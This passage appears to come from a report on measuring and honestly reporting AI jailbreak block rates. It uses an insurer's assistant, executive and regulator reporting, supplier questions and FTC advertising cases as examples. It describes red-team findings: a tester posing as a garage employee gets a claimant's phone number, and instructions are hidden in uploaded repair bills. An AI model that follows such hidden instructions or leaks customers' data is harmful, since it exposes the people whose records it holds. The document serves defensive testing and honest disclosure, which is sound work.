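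The White House accord of September 2026 relies on similar checks but has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, a regulator can't treat a signature as evidence that any of these exist.

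#### Whether the law should set a minimum

A legal minimum block rate would be simple to enforce and would stop developers from choosing their own threshold. But unless the law also fixed the unit counted, the attacks used and the judge that scores the responses, a developer could meet the minimum by adding attempts that are easy to block or by refusing legitimate requests more often.

A minimum block rate would make more sense for a test that the regulator runs itself, with secret prompts and a limit on false refusals. Until such a test exists, regulators would learn more by requiring anyone who publishes a block rate to also report the number of attempts, goals and successes, the configuration, and the judge's error rates. Illinois has taken a small step in this direction by requiring machine-readable summaries to make claims easier to verify.

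### A one-page report for executives

Executives usually need to decide whether to release a system, delay it or accept a particular risk. A block rate alone doesn't help much with this, because it omits what the successful attacks obtained and whether anyone can still repeat them.

Suppose the insurer wants to release the patched version of its assistant, on which testers broke 8 of 100 fresh goals. People read every answer that got past the filters and confirmed 10 successes in 1,000 attempts, so the block rate is 99 per cent by attempt. The report to the chief executive could look like this:

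| Item | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release version 14 to all customers on 1 July, or keep it with the current tenth of customers |
| Test | 100 goals, ten attempts each, in English, with both filters on |
| Worst open finding | A tester posing as a garage employee obtained a claimant's phone number in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Result and bound | Testers achieved 8 of 100 goals; the true share could be as high as 14% |
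| Trend on the fixed suite | Failures among the same 520 prompts: 0 in April, 0 in May, 3 in June after the supplier's update |
| False refusals | 4 of 200 ordinary questions |
| Not tested | Hidden instructions in uploaded repair bills |
| Accepted risk | The head of online claims accepts the untested bills until 30 September; nobody has accepted the phone-number leak |
| Reasons to reconsider | A confirmed disclosure to a real attacker, or another change to the supplier's model |
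| Recommendation | Delay the full release until the leak is closed and retested |

The worst open finding should come before any average. The assistant blocks 99 per cent of attempts overall but only 70 per cent of those using the garage trick, which accounts for 3 of the 10 successes. If attempts are independent, an attacker who repeats the trick ten times has about a 97 per cent chance of getting the number.

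The bound matters if the company has set a limit. Suppose the board wants attackers to achieve no more than 10 per cent of such goals within ten attempts. The test measured 8 per cent, but the 95 per cent upper bound is 14 per cent, so the test hasn't shown that the assistant is within the limit. If the share stayed at 8 per cent, the testers would need about 650 goals to bring the bound below 10 per cent. The board can pay for the larger test, accept the uncertainty or ask for a stronger assistant.

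The trend is useful only if the prompts and the judge stay the same. Three failures in 520 is still a low rate, but all three came after the supplier's update. If the failure rate had been constant from April to June, the chance of three independent failures all falling in June would be only about one in 27. That's a good reason to run the three prompts on both versions, which takes very little time. A new judge in June could have produced the same increase, so the report should mention any change of judge.

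Naming the person who accepts a risk prevents a common misunderstanding, where the security team thinks that reporting a problem is enough and the executives think that someone is fixing it. Under the European Commission's chapter, large developers make the executive responsible for a product manage its risks and have another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitor them. The second executive must not also run the business that creates the risks. A board committee oversees both. In the insurer's case, the head of online claims benefits from an early release, so the chief risk officer should review their acceptance of the risk before the chief executive relies on it.

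The line on reasons to reconsider also follows the chapter, which requires developers to describe the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their justification for release. Without this line, an approval from June can easily remain in force after two model updates. The insurer should write these conditions down before release, when doing so doesn't require anyone to admit that the release was a mistake.

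### Why a supplier's figure may not carry over

The insurer is also a customer, because it buys its model from a supplier. The supplier's block rate applies to the configuration the supplier tested, but the insurer adds its own instructions, data and tools.

Suppose the supplier's safeguards stop 99 per cent of attacks that people type into a chat window. The insurer's assistant also reads uploaded repair bills, and the safeguards stop only 80 per cent of attacks hidden in those. If a fifth of all attacks arrive in bills, the overall block rate is

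0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 80% = 95.2%

The share of successful attacks rises from 1 to 4.8 per cent, even though the supplier's figure was correct. Differences between real deployments can be larger, as they were for Claude Opus 4.6 between a coding environment and a graphical interface.

The insurer's own safeguards, such as letting the assistant read only the logged-in customer's file, can also make the assistant safer than you would expect from the supplier's figure.

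The EU's code accounts for the way the software around a model affects how well its safeguards work. Under the code, developers should consider foreseeable uses and update their reports when the model's integration into other systems changes materially. But the code's safety chapter applies to models, not to the finished systems that companies build with them, so those systems still need their own tests.

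CMS's *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, written for a law firm's clients, argues that a customer becomes responsible for all red teaming against malicious output once it adds retrieval, a common setup in which the model searches the customer's documents before answering. "All" seems too broad, since the supplier remains responsible for testing the model it sells. But the supplier can't test documents it has never seen, so the insurer should plan to test those itself.

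#### Questions for the supplier

The EU AI Act's *Annex XII* lists the documentation that model providers must give customers who build on their models. Under the code of practice, providers should normally supply it within 14 days of a request. The standard form includes licensing, intended uses, training data and energy consumption. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the form doesn't mention red-team results, and the detailed safety report goes to the AI Office. Customers who want red-team results should therefore ask for them before signing a contract.

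1. Which model version, filters and settings did you test, and will we receive the same ones?
2. How many goals and attempts did the test include, and how many succeeded?
3. Who or what judged the answers, and how often did that judge agree with people?
4. Could the attackers adapt, and did the same testers find a known weakness in another system?
5. Did the attacks include instructions hidden in documents, emails or web pages?
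6. How many legitimate requests from a business like ours do the safeguards refuse?
7. Which serious findings are still open, and will you tell us before you change the model or its filters?
8. May we attack our own deployment without losing our account?

A supplier may have good reasons to withhold the attack texts, which could help others break its model, but it has much less reason to withhold counts, dates and the configuration. If it won't disclose even these, the insurer should treat the percentage as advertising and rely on its own test. If the insurer tries 299 independent prompts in its own configuration and none succeeds, it can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 or higher on similar prompts with 95% confidence.

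The last question is easy to overlook, but a supplier that detects the insurer's test attacks might suspend the account the insurer uses to serve its customers. Written permission and a separate test account would prevent this, though the results apply to the customer account only if both accounts have the same safeguards.

### Claims without enough evidence

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that advertise deceptively. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If the company cites test results in an advertisement, it must have tests that show what it says they show.

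In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98 per cent accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found 53 per cent accuracy on general text, and the model's training suited it only to academic writing. A supplier would make a similar mistake by advertising a 99 per cent block rate for all jailbreaks when its filter stops 99 per cent of one kind of attack.

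In an earlier case, in 2024, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, lacked adequate evidence for its claim that nobody could fool its system with a photo or video. The FTC also alleged that the company had advertised training on millions of faces when it had used images of about 100,000 people and created variants of them. Testers exaggerate their evidence in the same way when they count thousands of reworded prompts as independent attacks.

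Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The cases still indicate that the FTC expects evidence as broad as the claim. "Blocks 99% of jailbreaks" is a broad claim because a buyer could reasonably take it to include attacks over many messages, in other languages and by people with unlimited tries.

The state laws on frontier models are narrower. California, New York and Illinois ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. These laws could cover an exaggerated claim about refusing help with biological weapons, but would not cover one about protecting customers' addresses.

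An honest company can use a detailed log to show that its claim was reasonable. Such a log can also count against a company that publishes a high average block rate while its testers have recorded a universal jailbreak that remains unfixed. Lawyers may therefore advise against keeping detailed records, but a company without them would have trouble showing any basis for its percentage.

### Rewriting "blocks 99% of jailbreaks"

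Suppose the insurer decides to license version 14 of its assistant to a smaller insurer, and its marketing department proposes the slogan "blocks 99% of jailbreaks". The figure is correct, since 990 of the 1,000 attempts in the log failed, but "jailbreaks" is the wrong word because a jailbreak is by definition an attack that works. The slogan also leaves out the 8 goals that attackers achieved.

The log supports a different statement for each reader:

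| Reader | Statement |
|---|---|
| Privacy regulator | "In June 2026, testers made ten attempts at each of 100 goals involving other customers' data. They tested version 14 in English with both filters on. Ten of the 1,000 attempts succeeded, on 8 goals. People read every answer that passed the filters. We excluded no attempts, and you may inspect the log and repeat the test." |
| Chief executive | "Within ten attempts, testers achieved 8 of 100 goals, and the true share could be as high as 14 per cent. One open weakness reveals a claimant's phone number about three times in ten. We recommend delaying the full release until we have fixed it." |
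| The smaller insurer | "In our own deployment, testers with ten attempts per goal achieved 8 of 100 goals. We have not tested hidden instructions in uploaded documents. Your results will depend on your data, instructions and filters, so we will give you the test to run before launch." |

The regulator gets the most detail about method because it may need to compare the result with another company's or repeat the test. The chief executive can leave most of that detail to the auditor but has to know about the open weakness. The smaller insurer should also get at least an outline of the weakness before connecting the assistant to its own customers' files.

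If the marketing department wants a short version, it could write "stopped 990 of 1,000 attack attempts in our June 2026 test; attackers achieved 8 of 100 goals". This is less impressive than the slogan, but the log supports both figures. The insurer should withdraw the claim when the supplier next updates the model, unless a new test gives a similar result.
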